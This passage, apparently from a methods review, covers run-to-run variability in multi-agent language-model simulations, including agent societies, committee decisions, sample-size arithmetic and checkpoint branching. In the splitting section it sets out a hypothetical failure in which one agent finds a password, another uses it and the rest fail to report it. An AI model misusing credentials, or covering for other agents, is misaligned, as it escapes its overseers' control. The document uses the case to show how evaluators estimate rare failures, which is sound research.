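| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, the effect of one format change nearly tripled and the effect of the other almost disappeared. Testing a model alone therefore does not show whether interaction will make it more or less sensitive to format changes.

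Some of the gap between the columns may have a simpler cause, a difference in the prompts. Against the program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points per round more with the table than with prose. That is the largest possible difference, so with the table it must have defected in practically every round, including the first. Against a copy of itself, it cooperated about 97 percent of the time. Before the first round, there are no earlier moves to distinguish one opponent from another, so the prompts for the two kinds of game probably differed in some way that affected its choice.

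Persona format can also matter in larger groups. Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation and rewrote their personas from bullet points into prose. In matched runs of the two formats with GPT-5.2, agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7 percent of the time, but directed it at the same agent only 55.1 percent of the time. With prose personas, agents interacted more with agents who disagreed with them. The change in how strongly the network divided by opinion was statistically significant for two of the four models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

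### A shift between configurations and a spread within one

The persona result is mainly a systematic shift. Ye and colleagues ran each format 30 times, and the averages differ by far more than chance could explain. Someone who used only the prose version would repeatedly see nearly full cooperation and have no reason to suspect that a list would reduce it to 23 percent.

Runs with the same configuration also diverged in this experiment. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 75.2-point difference runs from 62.0 to 88.3 points. With 30 pairs of runs, this implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 35 points across pairs. Since the prose runs cooperated almost all the time, most of that variation must come from the runs with the list. Some of those runs must have cooperated far more than others, even though they had the same prompt.

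Deterministic committees cannot show whether a wording has a consistent effect, because each wording has only one possible run. A wording that leads to the public option may consistently favour it, or may have changed a close decision that any other small change could have reversed. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by turning on random sampling and running every wording many times. A wording with a consistent effect would change how often each decision occurs. If all wordings produced the same mixture of decisions, the differences between the single runs would be accidental.

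### What fixing the seed achieves

Fixing the random seed and the numerical conditions makes a run with random sampling as repeatable as a run of the deterministic committees. An engineer debugging a failed run can then replay it, find the message where it went wrong, change that message and continue from there. Because the replay is exact up to that point, any later difference must come from the change. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai required an exact replay before every disturbance for the same reason.

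A repeatable result can still be unrepresentative. The immigration committee with roles reached its most common decision in only 11 of 20 runs. If its developers could fix the seed, they would get the same decision every time and learn no more from 100 runs than from one. They could also try several seeds and report only the most convenient result, which anyone could then reproduce exactly.

Using the same seed for two different prompts does not keep the runs comparable for long. Once the texts differ, the same random numbers select tokens from different probability distributions. To measure how often a configuration produces each decision, an evaluator has to vary the seed between runs, and can record each seed to replay any run later.

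## Agent societies run ten or more times: what repeats

An experimenter can compare runs of a committee by counting how often each decision occurs, but a simulated society has no single outcome. The experimenter can instead compare how much the agents talk, how tightly they cluster or which of them become close, and runs may agree on some of these measures and differ on others. Most published studies of simulated societies describe only one run. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran the same society ten times.

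### Fifty agents without a task

Each of the 50 agents has a fixed persona in its prompt and a memory that starts empty and holds whatever the agent writes to it. The agents have no task and no assigned partners. They communicate through a public feed, private messages and shared group workspaces. An agent takes a turn when a notification arrives or after 30 minutes without activity. It can then read, reply, post, write to its memory or stop.

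All agents ran on the open model Qwen3.5-122B at temperature 0.6, with no fixed seeds. The ten worlds began with identical personas, memories and schedules, so they differed only because of random sampling and its effect on the timing of turns. The researchers froze the model and its serving software before the first world started, so no update could cause differences between worlds. The ten worlds ran for about 700 hours in total, each for at least 65.

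At eleven checkpoints, the software saved every agent's complete state, including its persona, memory and conversation history. The researchers restored copies of the agents outside the running world and gave them a long series of personality and behaviour tests. Questioning the agents inside the world would have added the questions to their histories and could have changed what they did next. Experimenters can also start new runs from a saved state.

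### Contact narrows in every world

Two agents are in contact during an hour if one messages or mentions the other, or reads something the other wrote. They become a lasting pair, which Alisch and colleagues call a *sustained dyad*, once they have been in contact for seven hours in a row.

In all ten worlds, the agents first contacted many others and then dropped most of them. A pair that was talking but had not yet lasted seven hours had a 57 percent chance of falling silent in the next hour, and a silent pair had a 1.4 percent chance per hour of resuming. A lasting pair had an 81 percent chance of continuing. Over the 56 hours analysed, about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each world became lasting, an average of 3.2 lasting partners per agent.

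The researchers computed 37 measures for each world, such as the rates at which pairs form and dissolve and the clustering of the network. They counted a measure as stable if its standard deviation across the ten worlds was less than 0.71 times its mean, and 32 of the 37 passed. This criterion is lenient, because a count that averages 100 would pass with a standard deviation of 70, and single worlds could then easily produce 40 or 160. Most measures varied much less than the criterion allows. Among the 31 that the researchers plotted, the median ratio was 0.17 and the maximum was 0.46.

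The five measures that failed have means close to zero, such as the agents' preference for partners from their own region. Dividing the standard deviation by a mean near zero makes even a small spread look large. A correlation with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02 would fail, even though the preference would be negligible in every world, so these failures are weak evidence that the worlds differed.

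### Whether the same pairs formed again

If every world ends with about 81 lasting pairs, some pairs will appear in several worlds by chance. The researchers used two chance models to estimate how many.

1. In the first, every pair has the same 6.6 percent probability of lasting in each world, independently of the other worlds.
2. The second allows for some agents being more sociable than others. It keeps each agent's number of lasting partners in each world and reshuffles who those partners are. If A–B and C–D are lasting pairs, for example, a reshuffle can replace them with A–D and C–B.

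| Number of worlds in which a pair lasted | Pairs observed | Expected, equal chances | Expected, sociability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 544 | 605 | 549 |
| At least 2 | 174 | 168 | 189 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 30 | 53 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 3.5 | 12 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| At least 6 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| At least 7 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The stricter second model predicts that 12 pairs would last in four or more worlds, but 23 did (p < 0.0025). The excess also appears when the minimum contact time for a lasting pair is set at five to ten hours instead of seven, but not when it is set at four. Some agents therefore seem to suit each other even after a restart.

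The effect is small compared with the number of pairs that did not return. Of the 544 pairs that lasted in at least one world, 370 lasted in only one. The table also gives the overlap between worlds, because a pair that lasted in k worlds is shared by k(k − 1)/2 of the 45 combinations of two worlds. On average, two worlds shared 8.8 of their 81 lasting pairs, so using one world's lasting pairs to predict another's would be right about 11 percent of the time. The first chance model predicts an overlap of 5.3 pairs and the second 7.6. About two thirds of the overlap above the first model's prediction thus comes from the same agents being sociable each time, and one third from the particular pairing.

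### Early contact and accumulated memory

The longer a pair had been in contact, the more likely they were to keep talking, up to about 90 percent after seven hours. Feedback would produce this pattern, but so would selection, if well-suited pairs keep talking and the others drop out early. Assigning random pairs to talk for a few hours would distinguish between the two explanations.

Personality similarity barely predicted whether two agents would become a lasting pair. Their first two hours of contact predicted it better. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions became lasting pairs at 1.24 times the normal rate. But when the researchers fitted a prediction on nine worlds and tested it on the tenth, the amount of conversation in the first two hours was the best predictor. It ranked a pair that would last above one that would not about 75 percent of the time, compared with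 50 percent for guessing. Adding information about emotions improved the prediction by practically nothing.

Memory helped sustain an existing relationship. The researchers restarted one world from its final state after swapping two agents' memories and conversation histories but not their personas. One of the two, Leonard, had a lasting partner called Mary. In an unchanged restart, Mary addressed 574 messages to Leonard within a day. After the swap, she addressed none to him and 30 to the agent that now had his memory. This is a single case, but tests on copies of 20 other agents point the same way. Giving an agent the memory of a strongly authoritarian agent moved its test results about 60 percent of the way towards that agent's, slightly further than swapping personas did. Because each world builds up different memories, identical personas can end up with different partners.

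### Other models and other personas

The original configuration was the only one in which pairs re-formed more often than the stricter chance model predicted. With the same personas on Llama 4 Scout, 11 pairs lasted in at least three of ten worlds, compared with 21 expected by chance, and none lasted in four. Three other sets of personas, with five worlds each, also showed no excess. Five worlds are too few to rule out the effect, since random groups of five from the original ten worlds usually didn't show it either.

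Changing the model or the personas also changed the network. Agents had 2.6 lasting partners on average with Llama 4 Scout and 13 with a set of personas built from survey answers. In single worlds with GLM-4.5-Air and Gemini 3.8 Flash, they had 23 and 39 respectively, out of a possible 49. When agents stay in touch with most of the population, the same pairs recur in every world almost automatically, so their recurrence is weak evidence of attraction between particular agents.

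The Llama 4 Scout worlds also show how a single run can mislead. In the first world, pairs with strong, similar emotions became lasting pairs at 1.39 times the normal rate. Over ten worlds the ratio averaged 1.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The number of lasting pairs also varied threefold, from 31 to 97. Alisch and colleagues limit their claims of stability to runs of one configuration and expect agents with a shared task to maintain more contacts.

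### Thirty runs of a technology forum

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025, later revised) compared 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with the real forum on Voat, a defunct website similar to Reddit. Each run covered 30 days and used a different random seed. The agents had personas but no memory. The real data came from 30 separate 30-day windows in the forum's history. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets. The core is a densely connected group of users at the centre of the network.

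| Measure | 30 simulated runs | 30 real windows |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 593 (32) | 569 (146) |
| Comments | 904 (46) | 733 (263) |
| Users | 610 (30) | 591 (170) |
| Average toxicity score | 0.143 (0.016) | 0.119 (0.020) |
| Core, as a share of the main network | 19.6% (2.1) | 5.1% (1.9) |

The simulated runs were very alike. If 593 posts appeared independently, their number would have a standard deviation of about √593, or 24, and the observed standard deviation was 32. The number of posts varied more than four times as much across the real windows as across the runs. This larger spread does not show that the real forum was more path-dependent, because the real windows were successive periods of one history, during which the forum's size and the news changed, whereas every simulated run started from the same settings.

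The match in average activity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers set the agents' posting rates and population growth to fit the real forum. They report that the 99 percent confidence intervals for opening posts overlap, but they also calculate that their comparison would detect a true difference of the observed size only 5 percent of the time.

The 30 runs produced nearly the same value for the core, but it was almost four times that of the real forum. Similar results across runs show that a simulation is consistent, not that it is accurate. A simulation's settings can also affect its results far more than chance does. In a shorter version of the simulation, neutral personas reduced average toxicity by 47 percent, while the standard deviation between the 30 main runs was 11 percent of the mean.

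Tomašević and colleagues do not report which posts succeeded in each run. The most successful posts may well have differed between runs, because the simulated feed put posts with the most reactions first, just as the sorted song lists put the most downloaded songs first. All runs drew on the same catalogue of 1,000 web links, so comparing the reactions to each link across runs would show whether the same links succeeded each time.

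### Conversations that narrow in different places

Three runs per condition are enough to reveal a strong tendency but too few to measure differences between runs well. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic, and repeated this for three runs with each of five models. They converted every ten rounds of text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the distance between embeddings as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is near 0 for texts with the same meaning.

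The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they said soon stopped changing. In the second half of a run, the average distance in meaning from the first ten rounds was only 0.19. Kong and colleagues call this *semantic collapse*. They tried 13 kinds of remedy, including different prompts, mixed models and larger groups, but none reliably broadened the conversations while keeping them coherent. A single model that kept responding to its own text levelled off in a similar way, so the narrowing may come from the model rather than from interaction between agents.

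The narrowing occurred in run after run, but not always around the same subject. When the researchers grouped each model's embeddings by similarity, the groups matched particular runs more than early or late stages of the conversation. The group centres were only 0.16 apart on average, so the runs had settled in different but neighbouring areas.

The estimates of distance between runs are imprecise here because three runs give only three pairs to compare, and each run appears in two of them. In a check with more runs, the average standard error was 0.066 with three runs and 0.033 with six. With three runs of one model per condition, a remedy would have to change the distance at a given point in the conversation by about 0.19 to reach two standard errors, so moderate improvements could have gone unnoticed.

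A greater distance between runs is not always an improvement, either. Training one model to produce more diverse text increased the distance between its runs, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense. Raising Phi-4's temperature from 0 to 2 expanded its vocabulary 36-fold but reduced the distance between its runs from 0.45 to 0.02, probably because strings of nearly random words all have similar embeddings.

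### Repeatable statistics and repeatable identities

If two songs in a market exchange their download counts, the Gini coefficient stays the same but the winner may change. The number of lasting pairs and the size of a core are also *summary statistics* that ignore who holds which position. Feedback can make such a statistic come out the same in every run while chance decides who holds each position. For example, in the urn where the chance of picking an option is proportional to the square of its popularity, one of two equally good options takes over in every run, but each wins half of the runs.

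A society can look stable while a song market looks unpredictable because the two are judged by different measures. In the eight Music Lab worlds with sorted lists, the Gini coefficient and the top song's share both had standard deviations of less than 0.3 times their means, so they would easily pass the stability criterion of Alisch and colleagues, even though different songs won in different worlds. The ten agent societies, in turn, look unpredictable if we judge them by which pairs lasted.

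Land-use models have the same problem. *Path dependence and the validation of agent-based spatial models of land use*, by Brown, Page and colleagues (2005), distinguishes between matching the overall pattern of a city's growth and matching the locations of its buildings. In its model, residents prefer sites near services, and new services open near recent residents, so early settlement attracts more settlement nearby. *The Challenges of Non-Stationarity, Multi- and Equi-Finality in Validating Land Change Models*, by Brown, describes a test with 30 runs in which one run served as the true map. The model reproduced the pattern statistics well, but it placed only 1.13 times as many buildings correctly as random placement would. The "true" map came from the same model, so a wrong model of the process cannot explain the errors.

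Brown and colleagues therefore divide the map into places where the outcome is the same in nearly every run and places where it is not. An evaluator of an agent society can do the same by reporting the proportion of runs in which each agent, option or pair prevailed. No pair lasted in more than seven of the original ten worlds.

Summary statistics can differ from run to run, as the leader's final share does in a Pólya urn. The identity of the winner sometimes repeats; large populations in a naming game can settle on the same word every time. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, prove that in their model of a growing network, each type of agent (for example, all agents that use the larger of two models) reaches a fixed level of prominence in the long run. The proof does not identify which agents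 of that type become prominent.

An average over runs can also be predictable when single runs are not. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* predicts cascade sizes averaged over 100 runs. An average of 50 percent could mean that a post reaches half the network every time, or that it reaches everyone in half of the runs and almost no one in the rest.

A simulation can even match an average too closely. *SocioVerse2* (2026) compares language-model agents with older simulations that follow fixed rules. To measure how much agreement chance allows, it first scores ten reruns of each rule-based simulation against the same reference it uses for the language models. In a game where players try to be in the minority, two language models scored higher than the reruns because their runs were closer to the rule-based average than individual rule-based runs were. The language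 models reproduced too little of the variation, which an evaluator would miss by looking only at the score.

An evaluator therefore has to say which kind of quantity a claim is about and test that quantity across runs. Alisch and colleagues suggest that pairs that re-form could help predict how errors spread through a group of agents. Their data support predicting that an agent will have about three lasting partners who could pass on its errors. The data give much less support for predicting who those partners will be, because a contact map from one run would miss about 89 percent of the lasting pairs in the next.

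## How many runs an evaluation needs

The number of runs an evaluation needs depends on what it is meant to show. Ten runs are enough to show that the agents in a simulated society keep about three lasting partners each, but they cannot rule out a failure that occurs in one run out of twenty. In both cases, more agents or longer logs are a poor substitute for more runs.

### The run as the unit of evidence

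*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a network simulation that records a million packets in one run. All the packets share one network layout and one random seed, so they are a million observations of a single experimental unit. Treating them as independent is called *pseudoreplication*, and it can make confidence intervals far too narrow. The guide recommends reducing each run to one number, such as its average delay, and calculating all statistics from those numbers.

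The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would give as much information as the correlated ones collected. For a Pólya urn, it can be calculated from the correlation between two choices.

1. Let A make up a fraction m of the s starting balls. The first choice is A with probability m. The urn then holds sm + 1 A's among s + 1 balls, so the first two choices are both A with probability m(sm + 1)/(s + 1).
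2. Subtracting m² gives the covariance of the two choices, m(1 − m)/(s + 1). A single choice has variance m(1 − m), so the correlation is 1/(s + 1). Every other pair of choices has the same correlation, because the order of the choices does not affect the probability of a sequence.
3. If each pair of n observations has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent observations. Statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. For the urn it is (n + s)/(s + 1).
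4. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, n(s + 1)/(s + n).

This number never exceeds s + 1. With s = 2, a run of a million agents gives as much information about A's average share as three independent choices, and ten such runs give as much as 30.

Under self-correcting rules, the effective sample size has no fixed upper limit, but under some of them it grows very slowly as agents are added. Suppose each agent copies a random predecessor with probability b and otherwise tosses a coin. A thousand choices are then equivalent to 134 independent ones if b = 0.5, but only 3 if b = 0.9. A million choices are equivalent to about 69,000 if b = 0.5 and 12 if b = 0.9. If agents avoid popular options, the effective sample size can exceed the number of choices, because their choices offset one another.

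Even a weak correlation between agents limits the effective sample size of a large run. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.03, a run with any number of agents is equivalent to at most about 33 independent agents.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, estimated such correlations in groups of eight copies of one model. In some runs, the agents spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. In others, they only read a briefing. Each agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after, and the researchers compared each run's average change. In one of two scenarios, the average change was larger in all eight runs with discussion than in any of the five without. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an interacting population counts as one replicate,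 however many agents it has.

Their correlations do little to support this conclusion. The largest, 0.129, gives a design effect of 1.9, which makes 40 agents worth 21 independent ones, but it comes from runs in which the agents never talked to one another. In the runs with discussion, the correlations were −0.079 and 0.034. None of these figures is clearly different from zero, because with only five to eight runs per condition, estimates would vary by 0.07 to 0.09 even if the true correlation were zero. The better argument for counting runs is that evaluators rarely know the correlation well enough to calculate how many independent agents their runs are worth.

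### Finding a rare outcome or a second one

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance that R runs contain no failure is (1 − p)^R. When R runs show no failure, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/R).

| Runs, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
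| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For about 30 runs or more, 3/R is a good approximation. To keep the bound below 5 percent, an evaluator needs 59 runs if none fail and 93 if one fails. The bound does not depend on the number of agents, so ten clean runs with a thousand agents each give the same bound on the rate of failed runs as ten clean runs with five agents each.

By the same arithmetic, an evaluator can easily miss a second outcome. In the naming game with 10 GPT-4o agents, the less common word won 28 percent of runs. Three runs would all agree with probability 0.72³ + 0.28³, or 40 percent, so three matching runs are weak evidence that a configuration has only one outcome. Ten runs would show both words 96 percent of the time. With 100 agents, the less common word won 1.9 percent of runs, so an evaluator would need 157 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

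### Measuring spread and comparing two designs

Estimating how much runs differ takes more runs than estimating their average. If final shares follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for their standard deviation extends from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate after three runs, from 0.66 to 2.04 times after eight, and from 0.80 to 1.34 times after 30. Narrowing the interval to within about 10 percent of the estimate takes roughly 200 runs.

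When outcomes cluster around two values, the normal assumption fails, and the interval for the standard deviation can be too wide or too narrow. Suppose every run ends with all agents on A or all on B. If both outcomes are equally likely, the true standard deviation is 0.5. Eight runs give an estimate between 0.35 and 0.53 unless all eight end the same way, which happens in one of 128 evaluations on average, so the normal interval is much too wide. If B wins only 1.9 percent of runs, the true standard deviation is 0.14, but all eight runs end the same way in 86 percent of evaluations, making both the estimate and its interval zero. An evaluator should therefore look at the list of final outcomes before summarising it with a standard deviation.

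To compare two designs, let σ be the standard deviation of the final share across runs and δ the difference in average share that the evaluator wants to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent significance level, each design needs about

R = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

runs. In a Pólya urn with one starting ball of each colour, final shares are uniform between 0 and 1, so σ² = 1/12. Detecting a difference of 0.1 then takes about 131 runs of each design. With ten starting balls of each colour, σ² is 0.012 and 19 runs are enough. If every run ends in complete agreement, telling a 50 percent win rate from a 60 percent one takes nearly 390 runs of each design.

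*ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) shows that 20 runs per design can detect a large difference but can miss a moderate one. It rebuilds the naming game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varies details that a reader of the original paper might get wrong. In the baseline, the letter M won 7 of 20 runs, which gives a 95 percent interval of 18 to 57 percent for its win rate. The baseline is therefore consistent with a true win rate of 50 percent, as were six of the seven variants. Distinguishing 35 from 50 percent would take about 170 runs of each variant. The seventh variant told the model that it was a player, whereas the original prompt asks it to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. M won all 20 runs of that variant, a difference large enough for 20 runs to detect.

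Some comparisons have too few runs to find a statistically significant difference at the 0.05 level, whatever the results. With three runs of each design, the six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Zheng and colleagues note that an exact two-sided test therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.10, even if every run of one design beats every run of the other. With four runs of each, the minimum is 2/70, or 0.029.

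### More agents, more tasks or more runs

The table shows three ways to divide 10,000 agent choices among runs of a Pólya urn, with the total effective sample size for each.

| Design | s = 2 | s = 20 | s = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 10,000 agents | 3 | 21 | 197 |
| 10 runs of 1,000 agents | 30 | 206 | 1,675 |
| 100 runs of 100 agents | 294 | 1,750 | 6,700 |

More, smaller runs always give more information about the average share when starting a run uses none of the budget. If starting a run uses as much of the budget as c choices, the best number of agents per run is √(sc), which is 100 when s = 20 and c = 500.

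This calculation works because the average share in a Pólya urn is the same at every population size. In other systems the number of agents can change the outcome, as it did in the naming game, so an evaluation of a 40-agent system has to run 40 agents.

Shorter runs can also understate the spread between runs. In a Pólya urn with two starting balls, most of the spread has appeared after 30 draws, so short runs would reveal it. But in a committee whose discussions diverge over 20 rounds, runs of five rounds would understate it.

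When an evaluation measures an average over many tasks, adding new tasks may be more useful than repeating runs. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each with each of two prompts. About 80 percent of the problems had the same result in all five attempts. The variance of a model's score is (V + W/R)/N, where N is the number of problems, R the number of attempts at each, V the variance in success rates between problems, and W the average variance between attempts at the same problem. Repeating runs reduces only the W/R term, and even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by just 14 percent.

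Treating the 495 attempts with one prompt as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. Zhou and colleagues build on a 2024 guide by Evan Miller, which derives standard errors for clustered observations. They also cite a warning by Sam Bowyer and colleagues that the usual intervals, based on the central limit theorem, fail on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

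Repeating runs helps more when runs vary more. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, found that differences between repeated runs on the same data accounted for 26, 41 and 46 percent of the variance of a single decision for three commercial models. By the same formula, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for their average decision rate by 14, 23 and 27 percent. These estimates are exploratory and use three runs per data set. Testing whether a system decides one particular case consistently requires repeated runs on that case, however many other cases are evaluated.

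*Business Arena* (2026) splits the variance between models and runs in a simulated marketplace, where an agent's score is its final net worth. With ten runs per model, differences between models accounted for 64.8 percent of the variation and differences between runs of the same model for 35.2 percent. The first figure is slightly too high, because a ten-run average still contains some luck. After a correction for this, the reliability of a single run (the share of its variance that comes from lasting differences between models) is 0.626. For the average of k runs, the reliability is

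k × 0.626 / [1 + (k − 1) × 0.626],

which is 0.83 for three runs and 0.94 for ten. A reliability of 0.9 takes six. These values depend on the models in the comparison: if they were closer in ability, the same variation between runs would give a lower reliability.

Such a split can mislead if some runs never make a genuine attempt at the task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes runs that finished without one, for example because the agent used the wrong specialist model. It therefore reports separately how often runs make a genuine attempt and how much scores vary among those that do. Selecting runs by their outcome can bias the second figure, so the paper also gives the variance for all runs.

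### Pilots and stopping rules

A small pilot gives only a rough idea of how many runs the main evaluation needs, because the required number grows with the square of the standard deviation, which a small pilot estimates imprecisely. If a pilot of eight runs suggests 131 runs per design, the number needed could be anywhere from 57 to 543. Zhou and colleagues recommend pilots with only two or three attempts per problem, but those pilots can combine information from dozens of problems. Two or three runs of a single multi-agent task give a very poor estimate of how much its results vary.

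Stopping early saves runs when a configuration fails often. An evaluator can plan to reject a configuration at its first failure and pass it after 59 runs without one. A configuration that fails in at least 5 percent of runs will pass less than 5 percent of the time, and one that fails in 20 percent of runs takes five runs on average to reject. The evaluator must choose the stopping rule in advance. Someone who compares two identical designs, checks the p-value at ten equally spaced points and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will wrongly report a difference about 19 percent of the time.

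Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, propose a stopping rule for agent-based models, which traditionally simulate individuals that follow programmed rules. The modeller starts with at least 30 runs and adds one at a time until the variance divided by the mean has changed by less than a chosen threshold for a chosen number of runs in a row. Lofgren and colleagues reject significance tests for simulations because extra runs are usually easy to add, and with enough runs any difference becomes statistically significant.

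Runs with language models are seldom that cheap. A stable variance also does not prove that every outcome has appeared. In the naming game with 100 agents, there is a 46 percent chance that the first 40 runs all end with the same word. The variance then stays at zero, so a rule that starts with 30 runs and waits for ten small changes in variance would stop at run 40, and the evaluator would never see the other word.

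### Branching from saved checkpoints

Repeated runs show how much outcomes vary but not when the differences arise. To find that out, an evaluator can save the complete state of a run partway through and continue it several times with new random numbers. If all the continuations end the same way, the outcome was already settled at the checkpoint. If they vary as much as fresh runs do, the steps before the checkpoint had not narrowed the range of outcomes.

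The law of total variance quantifies this idea. Let Y be the final outcome, S the state at the checkpoint, and E[Y|S] the average outcome over all possible continuations from S.

1. Split the deviation of a run from the overall average into two parts: Y − E[Y] = (E[Y|S] − E[Y]) + (Y − E[Y|S]).
2. Square both sides and average over all runs. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because for any given S the first bracket is constant and the second averages to zero.
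3. What remains is Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|S]) + E[Var(Y|S)].

The first term is the variance already determined at the checkpoint, and the second is the variance that arises later. Dividing the first term by the total gives the fraction of the variance determined so far. For a Pólya urn after n draws, this fraction is n/(n + s), as derived earlier.

Suppose an evaluator saves four runs of a committee at rounds 5 and 15 and continues each run many times from both points. Y is 1 if the committee chooses A and 0 if it chooses B.

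| Saved run | A wins, continuing from round 5 | A wins, continuing from round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 100% |

The overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. At round 5, the variance between the four win rates is (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4²)/4 = 0.10, and the average variance within them is (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.09)/4 = 0.15. The first five rounds therefore account for 40 percent of the total variance. The same calculation for round 15 gives 0.205, or 82 percent, so 42 percent of the variance arises between rounds 5 and 15.

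With few continuations per checkpoint, chance makes the win rates look more different than they are. On average, it inflates the variance between them by the within-state variance divided by the number of continuations. With two continuations from each state at round 5, the measured variance would average 0.10 + 0.15/2 = 0.175, and the fraction determined would look like 70 percent instead of 40. The evaluator therefore has to estimate this excess and subtract it. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) analyses the bias and shows that the best way to divide a budget between starting states and continuations depends on the fraction being estimated, which the evaluator doesn't know at the outset.

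A simpler way to avoid the bias is to run two continuations from each of many checkpoints and measure the correlation between their outcomes. Because the two continuations share only the checkpoint's state, this correlation equals the fraction determined. If A and B are equally likely overall, a fraction of 40 percent means that 70 percent of pairs agree. Someone who has already completed 100 runs needs only one extra continuation from each, because the original ending is the other half of the pair. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the estimated fraction is about 9 percentage points.

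The law also applies to each random draw in turn, giving each draw its own term in the total variance. *A Variance-Decomposition Formula for Direct and Adjoint Monte Carlo Particle Transport Problems* (2026) uses it this way for simulated particles. In an agent system, checkpoints before and after each message could show which messages mattered most, but this would require an enormous number of continuations. It is more practical to start with a few widely spaced checkpoints and add more where the fraction rises fastest.

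*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) applies a similar split to agents that play the game Craftax. It groups seven continuations from one state by their first action. For a strong agent, differences between these groups accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variance in results, partly because all seven continuations began with the same action 85 percent of the time. For a weak agent, whose first actions varied more, the figure was 40.5 percent.

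Branching shows when an outcome becomes settled, but not which feature of the state settles it. To test a feature, the evaluator has to change it in the saved state and compare the continuations with those from the original state, as Alisch and colleagues did when they swapped two agents' memories. The saved state must be complete, including memories, unread messages and files. In a fully deterministic system, all continuations from the same state are identical, so branching can't show when the outcome becomes settled.

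*SocioVerse2* creates branches by replaying the recorded actions of a run up to a chosen step, which needs no new calls to the model. It then compares a branch that contains an intervention, such as a media campaign, with one that does not, and attributes any difference to the intervention alone. With random sampling, one pair of branches is not enough to justify this, because two branches without any intervention may also diverge after that step. Running several branches with the intervention and several without it would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

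### Rare events and the cost of branching

In molecular simulation, E[Y|S] is called the *committor* when there are two possible endings. It is the probability that a trajectory from state S reaches one ending before the other. *An exact multiple-time-step variational formulation for the committor and the transition rate* (2025) explains that computing it directly, by running many trajectories from the same state, takes too much computation for many systems. Researchers therefore estimate it from collections of short trajectories, assuming that the future depends only on the current state. For that assumption to hold for language-model agents, the state would have to include every memory and message, not just the vote tally.

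A related technique called *splitting* uses checkpoints to reach outcomes that ordinary runs rarely produce. Suppose a failure requires three steps: one agent finds a password, an agent uses it, and the others fail to report it. If each step has a probability of 0.1 once any earlier steps have happened, the failure occurs in about one run in 1,000. The evaluator saves runs that reach the first step, starts new continuations from them, and does the same at the second step. The evaluator then estimates the failure rate by multiplying the fractions of runs that complete each step.

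With 300 attempts at each step, these 900 partial runs would estimate the failure rate with a standard error of about 30 percent of that rate, if all attempts were independent. Ordinary replication would need about 11,000 full runs for the same precision. In practice, attempts that continue from the same checkpoint share a history, which lowers the effective sample size. The method also needs a list of intermediate steps, and it can miss failures that don't go through those steps.

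### Cheap agents and matched seeds

Simulating agents without model calls can make thousands of runs affordable. This works well when an agent's choice depends on a small number of possible states, as in the naming game. It works less well when agents write free text, because nobody can list every possible conversation in advance. Adding simulated runs also doesn't correct differences between the simulation and the real system. If a failure occurs in 5 percent of real runs but never in the simulation, more simulated runs will not reveal it.

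Agents that take little compute may reproduce a run's final state but not how quickly it gets there. SocioVerse2 repeated a classic model of residential segregation with language models in place of programmed rules. Given the same numerical information as the rules, the language-model agents were all satisfied with their location by step 12, following much the same course as the rule-based agents. Given a richer description that included moving costs and patience, they reached the same segregated pattern at step 18. A rule-based copy would therefore predict the richer version's final pattern but be wrong about when it settled.

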